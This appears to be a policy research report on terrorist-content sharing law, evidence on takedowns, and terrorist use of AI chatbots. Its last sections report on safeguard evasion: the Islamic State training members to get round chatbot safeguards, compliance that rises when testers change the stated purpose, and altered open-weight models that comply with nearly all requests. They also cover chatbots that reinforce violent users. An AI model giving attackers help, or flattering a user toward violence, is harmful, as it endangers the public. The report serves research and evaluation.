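The DSA has the lowest threshold, because it requires only a suspicion, covers threats to safety as well as life, and does not require the danger to be imminent. Suppose a moderator checks a hash match in a Belgian user's cloud storage and finds a document that lists weapons to buy and a mosque to attack in the spring. Article 18 of the DSA almost certainly requires a report. Article 14(5) of the EU's terrorist content regulation probably does not apply, because that regulation covers services that make content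 available to the public and the attack is months away. It is less clear whether the US exception applies, because the company would have to believe that an attack planned for the spring required disclosure now.

The US exception also does not clearly cover a disclosure to the Belgian police, because the act defines a "governmental entity" as a US federal, state or local body. An American company may have to send the document through a US agency or a European subsidiary.

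None of the three rules requires a company to look for threats, and the DSA forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor users. A company that never examines its users' files will rarely learn anything it has to report. The duty to report therefore falls most heavily on companies that already try to detect threats.

US law is much stricter about child abuse material. A provider that learns of an apparent offence must report it to NCMEC as soon as reasonably possible, and one that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so faces a fine of up to $1 million. The law expressly does not require providers to search for this material, which helps their scans count as private searches, which the Fourth Amendment does not restrict. Extending this model to terrorist content would be difficult, because an image of a child being abused is illegal almost regardless of who holds it, while a beheading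 video may be lawful in the United States and, for a journalist, in Europe too. If companies had to report every copy, they would report many people to the police who had committed no crime.

### What companies may tell one another

Under the Stored Communications Act, a provider can give another company a user's name or account details, but generally not private messages. It needs an exception, such as an emergency, to volunteer even the name to the US government. An American platform can therefore warn a competitor about an account more freely than it can warn the FBI, as long as it leaves out private messages.

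European data protection law, by contrast, limits sharing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, which includes most account names, so a company needs a legal basis to share them. When the DSA requires a company to report to the police, that duty is the legal basis. A company that warns a competitor usually has to rely on its "legitimate interests", which it must weigh against the user's rights. If the warning labels the account as jihadist or neo-Nazi, it also reveals religious or political beliefs, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The GDPR also restricts private companies' use of data about criminal offences.

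GIFCT's hashes avoid most of these legal restrictions because they contain no information about users. A hash of a recognisable person's photograph might still count as personal data for a company that can match it to the picture. The threat indicators that GIFCT's members want to exchange do contain information about users if they include accounts. Companies would then need a legal basis for sharing them, even with a confidentiality agreement.

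Competition law restricts what GIFCT members can agree to do with the information. If rival platforms agreed to ban the same users, a court could treat it as a group boycott, and a good motive is not an automatic defence. The Counter Extremism Project objected to GIFCT's rule that each member makes its own decisions, but the rule reduces that legal risk.

The cost of a lawsuit can matter as much as its merits. In August 2024 X sued the World Federation of Advertisers over the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, a small initiative that had set shared standards on harmful content near advertisements. X alleged an illegal boycott. The federation closed the initiative within days, citing limited resources. GIFCT has a small budget and would also struggle to defend a long antitrust case.

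Companies that share information about cyber attacks have more protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields them from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with one another or with the federal government, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat.

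The law's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A spending bill introduced in the House on 8 December would extend it again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The law concerns malware, but Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long renewal unless Congress also forbids officials to pressure platforms over speech, the issue disputed in *Murthy*. Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange such information, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, but that uncertainty about the law's future may have put off new participants.

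Even a permanent renewal of the act would do little to help share information on terrorist content. The act covers information about attacks on computer systems, such as malicious code, so an extremist's manifesto or account name would not normally qualify. Congress could create similar legal protection for sharing terrorist threat indicators, but it would have to define them, which is harder than defining malware because much of what an extremist posts is lawful speech.

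### How far the rules reach a chatbot

Legislators wrote none of these laws with chatbots in mind. *Vullo* is the easiest to extend to AI developers, since they are private companies that officials can threaten like any other. It is less clear whether a model's answers count as speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that they do, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI.

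Outsiders also know little about how often officials pressure developers. To find out, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, filed freedom of information requests in five countries in the summer of 2026. All five refused, according to *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (Asare-Kyei, 2026). The public may therefore have no way of knowing whether a government has asked a developer to change what its model tells users about an armed group.

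The Stored Communications Act probably covers chatbots, but no court has settled the matter. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that both prompts and answers are the contents of communications. Courts have long treated what people type into websites the same way, even though a computer receives it. Federal agents cited the act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data in 2025, so they seem to agree, although Pfefferkorn concedes that they may have just copied a template. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* also thought the act likely covers many chatbots. A possible counterargument is that the developer is the intended recipient of a prompt, and the act allows a recipient to consent to disclosure.

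A 2024 California ruling could leave AI developers outside the act. A murder defendant sought the victim's messages from Snap and Meta, and the California Court of Appeal held that the act did not restrict the companies because they could access and use customers' data for their own business purposes. By that reasoning, the act would probably not restrict a developer that trains its models on conversations either. Pell and Salgado wrote that no other court had made a similar ruling. The case went to the California Supreme Court, where the digital rights group EFF urged the judges to overturn the ruling because it would let providers voluntarily give users' messages to other companies. Pell and Salgado's *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (2026) proposed that Congress replace the act's differing rules on government demands for content with a single warrant requirement.

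If the act does not cover a developer, its emergency exception does not limit what the developer can volunteer to the police, so the company's own policy matters more. OpenAI (2026) says it will disclose user data to governments only through valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. This policy closely follows the act, but OpenAI could rewrite it without any change in the law. The current wording also leaves OpenAI to decide what counts as an emergency, as it had to with the user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada.

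When police demand a user's conversations, the Fourth Amendment may also protect the user. Courts have traditionally held that people lose constitutional privacy protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court narrowed that doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. It held that police carry out a search when they obtain phone location records from a technology company, even if the records cover only a short period, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant in the case was reasonable.

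The court in *Chatrie* did not decide whether chatbot conversations get the same protection. These conversations can reveal far more than a phone's location, but users type them deliberately. According to a Common Dreams commentary, Judge Sidney Stein found in January 2026, in the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, that users' privacy interests were weaker in chat logs than in wiretapped calls because users had chosen to disclose what was in the chats. That ruling concerned evidence in a civil case and came before *Chatrie*, so it is a weak guide to what the police may do.

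The warrant that Pfefferkorn discusses was unusual because it required OpenAI to identify a user from a prompt and ChatGPT's answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) recounts that investigators did not know the name of a suspect in a child exploitation case, but the suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. In a terrorism case, the police might want to know everyone who asked about a particular explosive. That list could include an attacker, but also chemistry students, novelists and content moderators. Pfefferkorn urges AI companies to resist such broad demands, because similar warrants for location data grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants Google received.

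*Wilson* could matter when a developer voluntarily gives police a conversation. Developers use classifiers to flag dangerous chats, and a classifier's result is less certain than a hash match. If nobody at the company has read the conversation, an officer who opens it without a warrant may be conducting an unlawful search, as the officer in San Diego did.

The EU regulation on terrorist content does not cover private chatbot conversations, but it might cover a chat that someone publishes through a share link. Article 18 of the DSA covers private storage too if the service counts as hosting, meaning that it stores information users provide at their request. Uploaded files and saved prompts seem to fit that definition, but the model's answers fit less well because the user did not provide them. The GDPR applies to the whole conversation if it relates to an identifiable person.

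How much information a government can obtain depends on what data a company holds as well as what the law covers. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include companies, academics and civil society groups, convened its members and outside experts to discuss government demands on AI companies. According to GNI's account, *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told them that developers may hold conversation histories and inferences about a user as well as account details. AI agents connected to someone's email or browser may also have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords. Governments can get this information only if the company keeps it and can link it to a person.

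Participants saw trade-offs between keeping data for safety work and deleting it for privacy. A developer that stores a year of conversations can check whether a newly identified attacker used its model, but the police can also ask it for everyone else's conversations from that year. If it deletes conversations after a few days, it has much less to give the police or to learn from after an attack.

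## Does the sharing reduce terrorist content, and at what cost?

Sharing information on terrorist content succeeds if fewer people see the material, copies spread more slowly or terrorists carry out fewer attacks. Almost all the published figures measure something else. GIFCT's report on 2025 highlights the size of its database, the number of activations and its members' combined total of at least five billion monthly users. Governments count referrals and removal orders.

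These figures measure how much work people did. If removals rise, companies may be getting better at finding propaganda, or supporters may be posting more of it. Percentages can mislead too. In 2017 Facebook announced that it found 99 per cent of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed before any user reported it. *Disrupting Daesh*, a study by Conway and colleagues, points out that Facebook did not publish how much it removed. If it removed 1,000 items and had found 990 of them itself, the figure would be 99 per cent however many other items stayed up.

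Attacks are too rare for annual counts to establish whether sharing information prevents them. Europol counted 22 completed attacks in the EU in 2025, and a total that small can easily change by five from one year to the next by chance alone. Even if better sharing prevented a fifth of all attacks, the drop might be indistinguishable from chance.

### Islamic State supporters on Twitter

The best evidence concerns what happens when a platform removes supporters' accounts. Conway and colleagues followed 722 accounts that supported the Islamic State and were active on Twitter between 1 February and 7 April 2017. For comparison, they followed 451 accounts that supported other jihadist groups, such as the Taliban.

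Twitter suspended about 65 per cent of the Islamic State accounts before they were 70 days old, but fewer than 20 per cent of the others. More than a quarter of the Islamic State accounts lasted no more than five days. Few had time to build a following, and the median was 14 followers, compared with 177 for similar accounts in 2014. The researchers concluded that the group's once lively community on Twitter had almost ceased to exist.

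The Islamic State was also losing territory in those years and might have lost followers anyway. The comparison with other jihadists partly addresses this objection, because they used the same platform in the same months, faced much less pressure and had 13 times as many followers. But the researchers chose the other jihadists' accounts for convenience, so those accounts may not be typical. The study probably understates what Twitter did, because Twitter suspended some accounts within minutes, before the researchers could record them.

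The suspensions did not stop the group from distributing propaganda. On 3 April 2017, 153 accounts, nearly all run by supporters, posted links to that day's official releases. By the end of the next day, Twitter had removed about two-thirds of these accounts, but supporters had opened a similar number of new ones to distribute the next batch.

The researchers also checked whether the linked files were still online at 39 other services and on the group's own server. By 12 April, 72 per cent of the links from their February sample had stopped working, as had 66 per cent from March and 72 per cent from April. The same share had gone from the April links, which were about a week old, as from the February links, which were two months old. Hosts apparently removed a file within days or not at all, although they may also have become faster by April. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement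 across platforms in 2025 or 2026, so the most useful figures on how long known terrorist files stay online are nearly ten years old.

Conway and colleagues tested the effect of removal, not of sharing. Their results show that a determined platform can break up a network of supporters, but not how much another company's hashes would have helped. Twitter said its own spam-fighting tools had flagged 95 per cent of the accounts it suspended for promoting terrorism in the first half of 2017, when the shared hash database was only a few months old.

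### Europol's two actions on Telegram

By 2017, Islamic State supporters had moved most of their community to Telegram. Europol organised action days against jihadist networks there in October 2018 and November 2019. *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, a 2021 study by Amarasingam, Maher and Winter for the British security research centre CREST, compared the two operations using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups.

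| | After October 2018 | After November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on jihadist activity | Modest | Large and lasting |
| New channels | 12 | 105 |
| Average life of a new channel | 302 days | 14 days |
| Average posts a day in a new channel | 4.6 | 56.8 |

Total activity fell sharply after the 2019 action, although supporters opened almost nine times as many new channels. They needed new ones because Telegram kept deleting the old ones, so counting only new channels would wrongly suggest that the action had failed.

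Other researchers also saw little effect from the earlier attempts. Online Jihad's *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019), published a few months before the second action, described the network as vast and still working. It reported that deletions had mostly hit peripheral channels, which inconvenienced outside commentators more than core supporters.

Amarasingam and colleagues attribute the difference to sustained pressure and to the police operations that accompanied the deletions in 2019, which makes it impossible to say how much the deletions achieved on their own. The Islamic State had also lost its last territory in Syria that March and its leader in October, but neither loss explains well why activity on Telegram dropped just after the action and stayed low. This study provides the strongest evidence of any for cooperation between governments and a platform, but it concerns police action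 against channels and provides little evidence about shared hashes.

### Where the supporters went

After the 2019 action, supporters tried Twitter again, along with Rocket.Chat, TamTam, nandbox and Hoop Messenger. Some of these moves looked successful at first. Amarasingam's *Telegram Deplatforming ISIS Has Given Them Something to Fight For*, written soon afterwards, reported that supporters had established themselves firmly on TamTam and Hoop. A fellow researcher told Amarasingam that TamTam felt like the early days of the Islamic State on Telegram. But ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*, a 2024 analysis, calls the move to TamTam a failure.

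The same analysis gives a rare figure for how many people follow a group to a new service. A neo-Nazi group with more than 13,000 subscribers on Telegram began moving to another platform in September 2024. When ISD, a research organisation, wrote about the move, the group had nearly 1,000 subscribers there, about one for every 13 on Telegram. The group was moving ahead of an expected crackdown, so many subscribers may have seen no reason to hurry.

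Some communities are harder to scatter. In 2022 several internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum known for its harassment campaigns. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson found in *The Streisand Effect in Action* that the forum's traffic split between several domains, but users quickly returned once it was back. Kiwi Farms had its own site to restore, whereas supporters on Telegram had to rebuild each channel and find its audience again, often every two weeks.

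A smaller service exposes fewer newcomers to propaganda, but the people who move there may be more committed. Conway and colleagues suspected this was true of Telegram, where channel owners also had more control over who could join and speak. Amarasingam also warned that those who remain after a takedown often come to hold their beliefs more firmly. Neither measured whether these users became more likely to commit violence.

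A study of a single platform can count a removal as a success when the video has only moved to another platform. *Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem*, a 2019 paper from the British security think tank RUSI, reported that jihadist content was still widely accessible on mainstream social media and that supporters were using Telegram to coordinate "raids" on larger sites. It therefore urged researchers and companies to look at the whole network of platforms.

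### What the EU's removal orders have achieved

The European Commission's evaluation of November 2026 found that the regulation on terrorist content had been effective in limiting terrorism and extremism online, according to Al Bayan's *المفوضية الأوروبية* (2026). The 92 per cent removal rate for orders shows that companies usually comply, but it does not measure how much terrorist content Europeans still see.

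The Commission had asked for more than this. According to ICCT's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) 2021/784 addressing the dissemination of terrorist content online*, the Commission ordered a study of all 27 member states from June 2022 to the end of 2024 to determine what the regulation contributed to public security and how it affected fundamental rights. The European Commission (2026) had already said in February that it would consider revising the regulation in light of the evaluation.

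WODC's *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (July 2026) could not establish whether the amount of terrorist content had fallen, because nobody had measured it before the law took effect. The consultancy Ecorys, which also worked on the Commission's study, carried out the evaluation for WODC, a Dutch government research centre. The evaluators interviewed 28 people and compared the Netherlands with Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The Dutch authority issued about 330 removal orders in 2024 and 2025, and companies obeyed almost all of them in time. The evaluators thought it plausible that the orders made some kinds of content less visible.

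The one-hour deadline is also a poor measure of how long people can see a post, because it starts only when the host receives an order. Dutch officials first search for content by hand, assess it and check with the police that an order will not spoil an investigation. If viewers could copy a video for four days before the order arrived, and the host then removed it in 20 minutes, the statistics would still record prompt compliance.

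### Lost evidence of war crimes

The best-documented cost is the loss of videos from the war in Syria. Hundreds of thousands disappeared after YouTube introduced new policies in 2017 against graphic material and support for terrorism, according to The New Arab's *Assad's crimes may be forgotten*. Scripps News reported that YouTube had wrongly deleted thousands of videos and had not yet restored many of them. YouTube also deleted the account of Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently, an activist group that documented the Islamic State's abuses.

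Such videos can serve as evidence in court. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for a Libyan commander, based mostly on videos and social media posts. *Vital human rights evidence* (2017), an article by the human rights group WITNESS, quotes Hadi Al Khatib, the founder of the Syrian Archive, as saying that a video may be the only evidence of what happened at a particular time and place. The Violations Documentation Center, which recorded abuses in Syria, lost its whole YouTube channel.

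The Syrian Archive, now part of the organisation Mnemonic, collects and preserves this material. By March 2021 it had helped restore more than 650,000 videos that YouTube had removed since 2017, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar. Dia Kayyali of Mnemonic called the losses "a steady and ongoing bleeding-out of this body of evidence". The number restored is large enough to show a serious problem, but it does not establish how many videos YouTube wrongly removed or what share of all removals they made up.

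These reports attribute the mistakes to YouTube's own policies and software, not the shared database. A shared hash can lead other companies to make the same kind of mistake, but nobody has documented how often that happens.

Defenders of removal can reply that a company need not show a video to the public to preserve it. A video of an execution filmed by the killers may be both propaganda and evidence, and the victim's family has good reason to want it off YouTube. The restorations show that YouTube had often kept the files. Companies must also preserve content for six months after removing it under the EU regulation, for use in appeals and terrorism investigations. This reply holds as long as the file exists, but war crimes investigators may not know which video they need until years later.

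### Journalism and speech in Arabic

When YouTube, Facebook and Twitter sent staff home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, they warned that they would rely more on automated removal and might remove some content in error. The Star's *‘Lost memories’* (2020), a Reuters report, describes how Baraa Razzouk, a student journalist, lost videos of daily life in Idlib, in north-western Syria.

Even researchers struggle to automate such judgements. Conway and colleagues trained a classifier to separate supporters from journalists and academics, but still had to exclude some accounts by hand, such as those that shared Islamic State news releases to inform others. A platform that scans millions of posts cannot check each one that carefully.

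FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) concludes that moderation by authorities and platforms can affect Muslims and Arabic speakers disproportionately, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. The experts FRA interviewed see a problem, but their accounts do not show how much more often platforms wrongly remove posts in Arabic than in German.

The Dutch evaluators, by contrast, found no sign that removal orders led to systematic removal of lawful content. Several officials normally assess each item and consider freedom of expression before the authority acts. But nobody had appealed against a Dutch order, so no court had checked the officials' judgement. The orders may have been correct, or the people affected may not have known how to object or may have preferred not to identify themselves. In Germany, all six objections in 2025 succeeded.

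Both findings may well be right. Dutch officials chose about 330 items in two years, while a large platform's software can remove more than that in a minute. Officials can still make mistakes, but automated removal by companies probably produces far more.

### The burden on small companies

To be sure of meeting the EU's one-hour deadline, a small file host needs someone available at all hours, even if no order ever comes, whereas a large platform already has staff on duty day and night. According to WODC, hosting companies are generally positive about how the orders work in practice but find the deadline difficult.

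The burden also falls unevenly, because the Dutch authority has trouble reaching companies that have no office or representative in the EU. A small Dutch host that responds to the authority has to organise its work to meet the deadline, while supporters of terrorist groups can upload the same file to a foreign host that never replies.

The usual reply to concerns about the burden on small companies is that they can get help. Tech Against Terrorism Europe's *European Commission Report* notes that the Commission has highlighted the group's work with smaller hosts. The Dutch authority had also not fined anyone by mid-2026. The evaluators recommended that the Netherlands consider using referrals, which give a company more time to respond. This would ease the burden but weaken legal protection for users.

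### What a sound test would need

Researchers could take newly released propaganda files and check every few hours where copies are online, both on the services of GIFCT's members and elsewhere. Conway and colleagues did something close to this in 2017. To measure exposure, researchers would also need to know how many people viewed each copy before it was removed, which usually requires the company's records.

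Measuring what sharing adds is harder, but members could do it without leaving terrorist content online for an experiment. Whenever an upload matched another company's hash, the member would record whether its own systems had also flagged the file. The proportion they had missed would be direct evidence of how much the shared hashes help that company. The results would probably differ between YouTube and a small file host, so an average for all members would be of little use.

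To estimate error rates, outside reviewers would need random samples of removed posts in several languages, with their captions and accounts, and not just samples of hashes. They would also need samples of posts that stayed up, because otherwise a company could reduce its error rate by removing less.

Regulators have begun to obtain some of this information. Ofcom (2026) said in May that evidence from outside organisations suggested that illegal hate and terrorist content persisted on some of the largest social media sites. X then promised to review suspected content within an average of 24 hours of a user's report, and 85 per cent of it within 48 hours, according to News4Jax's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). It also agreed to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year, and Ofcom announced in October that it had received the first report. The data will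 show how quickly X reviews what users report, but not how long a post was online before someone reported it or how often X's reviewers made the wrong decision.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved academic researchers can also request data from very large platforms to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. The Act doesn't give them a right to data from GIFCT or from the small file-sharing sites that supporters of terrorist groups often link to.

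## How do terrorists use AI systems?

Outsiders cannot count conversations with a chatbot the way Conway and colleagues counted propaganda posts on Twitter, a public platform. The public learns about terrorists' use of AI from material that supporters post, evidence that police find after an attack or arrest, interviews with former fighters, and tests in which researchers pose as attackers to see how the models respond.

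This evidence leaves little doubt that supporters of terrorist groups use AI to make and translate propaganda. It also shows that some attackers asked chatbots for help with planning, but it rarely shows whether the help made a difference. The evidence that AI recruits or radicalises people is the weakest, partly because it is hard to establish what changed someone's mind.

### Propaganda and translation

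Wells (2024), in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat*, found that terrorists had begun limited experiments with generative AI, mostly for propaganda. By 2025 Europol was finding AI-made images, audio and video from several movements. GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) also describes rapid translation and mass production of memes and coded messages, often meant to get past moderators.

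Supporters can already alter an image so that it no longer matches a hash, since a slight crop defeats PDQ. Wells worried that AI would help them alter files in this way, but AI matters more because of the number of versions it can produce. A company that hashes altered copies one by one will fall behind if every upload is different. Quick translation multiplies the versions of a document in the same way.

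It is less clear that more propaganda brings a larger audience. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that generative AI makes persuasive content far cheaper to produce, but predicts that the overall effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". On Twitter in 2017, the Islamic State's main difficulty was reaching an audience rather than producing propaganda, because constant suspensions left its supporters with hardly any followers.

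### Recruitment and radicalisation

A terrorist group can build a chatbot to win recruits, or an ordinary chatbot can agree too readily with a user who is already angry. Trust and safety staff interviewed for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) said that both kinds of extremist recruitment bot already exist. They are well placed to notice such bots, but interviews cannot show how many there are or whether anyone has joined a group because of one.

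GIFCT's working group considered recruitment a less prevalent threat than attack planning or radicalisation. It used "recruitment" mainly to mean using AI to find people who might be receptive and tailor messages to them. It was more concerned about chatbots and companion apps that build an emotional attachment, remember a user's beliefs and reinforce them over time.

ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026) treats conversations with chatbots as a new setting for radicalisation. Normally only the user sees a chatbot's replies, so other people can't challenge them as they could a forum post. Varga's *The Counterterrorism Blind Spot* (2026) describes a growing cluster of violent incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which AI played a part. According to the paper, counter-terrorism officials' usual methods, such as social media monitoring and informants, are not designed to detect AI's role in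 these incidents.

Finding a disturbing conversation after an attack does not show that the chatbot caused the attack. The user may have already intended to attack and chosen the chatbot because it would not argue. To tell which happened, researchers would need the user's earlier conversations, and ideally those of similar users whose chatbot had challenged them.

The Christchurch Call Foundation and Digital Public Square are developing a benchmark that simulates conversations with someone at risk of radicalisation and assesses how different chatbots respond. This could reveal which chatbots encourage violence, though not what a real person would do after receiving the reply.

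### What police and researchers have said about particular attacks

For attack planning, there are at least named cases. The table gives four from 2025 and one from 2026.

| Attack or plot | Reported use of AI | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Guidance on explosives and on evading the police | Police and logs from the investigation |
| Palm Springs, California, May 2025 | Help with planning a bombing | FBI statement |
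| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Months of work on a manifesto and a plan | Analysis published by GNET |
| New Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making | Tech Against Terrorism |
| Montreal, August 2026 (arrest before any attack) | Possible help with planning | Police allegation |

The Las Vegas case has some of the firmest evidence, because investigators had logs of what the attacker asked ChatGPT. In Pirkkala, a 16-year-old stabbed three female classmates after months of using a chatbot, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. A stabbing takes little technical knowledge, so the chatbot probably mattered more for the manifesto, or for keeping the attacker engaged with the plan, than for the method of attack.

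The New Delhi and Montreal cases are less certain. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reported Tech Against Terrorism's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT before the deadly explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi. In Montreal, police suspect a teenager of planning a school attack motivated by extremist ideology, but most details remain confidential, as ICCT's *Tell me how to make a bomb* notes. Courts may also hear more about AI from civil suits, such as the one a victim's family brought against OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge attack.

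GIFCT's report also lists the New Orleans attack of January 2025 among those that reportedly involved AI. The report cites a news story about the attacker's smart glasses, which is much weaker evidence than a record of someone asking a chatbot how to carry out an attack.

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", according to its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The cases include violent extremism and other mass violence as well as terrorism. They involved at least 11 tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. These are the deaths in the attacks concerned, and some or all of them might have happened without AI.

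The number of cases in which attackers used AI would probably rise even if AI made no attack easier. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will have used one too, just as nearly all of them now own a phone. A more useful measure would be how many attackers got something from a chatbot that they had tried and failed to get elsewhere.

### The Cambridge study of Boko Haram

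The most detailed account of an organisation using AI is a study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, published on 10 July 2026 by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-eastern Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees came from both factions, one of which is the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP).

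The interviewees said that both factions used AI to troubleshoot weapons, plan operations, avoid detection and review missions afterwards. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich's conclusion that specialised units and internal training had made this use "institutionalized". The members named ordinary commercial products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that the Islamic State has also offered training in getting round safeguards since 2023, and has taught some Boko Haram commanders.

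This differs sharply from earlier accounts. A GNET article in June 2025 described terrorist groups' use of AI in Africa as "emerging, with little sophistication", and cited ISWAP's use of it to edit videos and written messages. The two accounts may be compatible, because outside researchers can see the videos ISWAP edits but not the questions its commanders ask AI systems about missions. They may therefore have judged the group's use of AI by its most visible part.

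Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade but told a reporter that the interviews still required a great deal of trust-building, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). Few researchers could have conducted them. But the interviewees were mostly mid-level commanders and technical specialists, the members most likely to have used AI, so their accounts are weak evidence of how common AI use was in the ranks. Their experience of AI in the group also dates from 2024 or earlier, and the models they used were much weaker than today's and had different safeguards.

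Interviews also depend on memory, and former fighters may have reasons to exaggerate or understate the group's abilities. The companies whose products the members named could check some of these claims against their records, if they still have them and can identify the accounts. Without such a check, the study is good evidence that Boko Haram used AI in its operations, but weaker evidence of how much AI improved them.

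Researchers believe that JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali, has used AI to help modify drones, according to the German broadcaster DW. DW also reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that counters online threats, found Telegram channels where supporters of the Islamic State and of right-wing groups exchanged prompts and links to conversations, and shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. In these cases, the platform can see users' discussion of the chatbot, while the developer can see their conversations with it.

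### How much the sceptics still have right

Two months before the Cambridge study, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin argued in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026) that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient but that there was little evidence of a significant gain in operational capability. They thought worst-case speculation had shaped many of the predictions, and pointed out that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt.

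The Cambridge study weakens one part of this argument, since its interviewees described operational use that had already happened. A chatbot that answers spoken questions is also very cheap and simple, so terrorists' conservatism about technology is no longer much reason to expect them to avoid AI. The claim about capability has held up better, since nobody has shown that Boko Haram carried out more attacks, or deadlier ones, because of AI.

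Broekaert and Clarke, who studied the Islamic State's record of innovation, take an intermediate position. They conclude that AI makes worst-case scenarios more severe but only moderately worsens more likely threats, such as propaganda and operational planning. They add that small gains in efficiency can build up over time. Their assessment seems the most plausible reading of the cases so far, but the models are improving so quickly that it could become outdated.

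### GIFCT's threat matrix

In December 2025, GIFCT's AI working group of technology companies, governments and civil society organisations ranked nine main threats by likelihood and potential harm. Its report groups them under mobilisation (preparing an attack), radicalisation and recruitment. The last column of the table below summarises the report's comments.

| Area | Threat | Comment in the report |
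|---|---|---|
| Mobilisation | Finding knowledge about weapons or tactics | A priority |
| Mobilisation | Planning a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Less likely, but with a higher impact |
| Mobilisation | Planning attacks and setting up infrastructure for cyber attacks | A priority |
| Mobilisation | Rehearsing attacks in simulations | Emerging |
| Radicalisation | Producing, refining and translating propaganda | Requires less technical skill than before |
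| Radicalisation | Evading moderation | Often a purpose of the altered material |
| Radicalisation | Spreading content through AI-assisted networks | A pattern for companies to monitor |
| Radicalisation | Building attachment through chatbots and personas | Can normalise violence over time |
| Recruitment | Identifying people who may be receptive | Recruitment is less prevalent than the other two areas |

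GIFCT produced the scores by combining the group's expertise, evidence from completed and foiled attacks, and discussion of each threat. The scores are structured expert judgement and cannot be converted into probabilities. The report does not state how much weight GIFCT gave each of these inputs, so another group of experts could produce a different matrix from the same cases.

Some of the participants may have known more than the public does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft took part in GIFCT's working groups that year, and each can see how people misuse its own models. Readers cannot tell which scores in the matrix rest on such knowledge and which rest on public news reports. The matrix is still useful for deciding what to look at first. According to Tech Against Terrorism, Western governments' reviews of new models focus on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons,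 while the group's two priorities also include help with more conventional attacks.

### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Researchers can also directly measure what information a model will give an attacker. In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism published a benchmark that it designed, ran, graded and paid for itself. The benchmark put almost 2,500 questions in English to 27 models, covering 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had identified. Each question was asked separately, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

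About a third of the answers were useful, meaning they gave an attacker significantly more than a web search would. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time, and in another 15 per cent of cases they began by refusing but then answered. Roughly one in ten answers must therefore have been neither a full refusal nor useful, so a refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety.

The models' safeguards were strongest for explosives, the most familiar danger. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about some other weapons. Their responses also depended heavily on what users said about themselves. When the testers changed only the stated purpose of a request, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent.

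The models varied widely in safety. Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom. Whether a model was open or closed did not predict how safe it was. But open-weight models can lose their safeguards completely, and two altered versions in the sample complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

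Those two altered versions raise the average. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* gives the exact share of useful answers as 32 per cent. If nearly all their answers were useful, the share for the other 25 models was about 27 per cent. Each model answered only about 90 questions, three or four per kind of misuse, so small differences in rank mean little.

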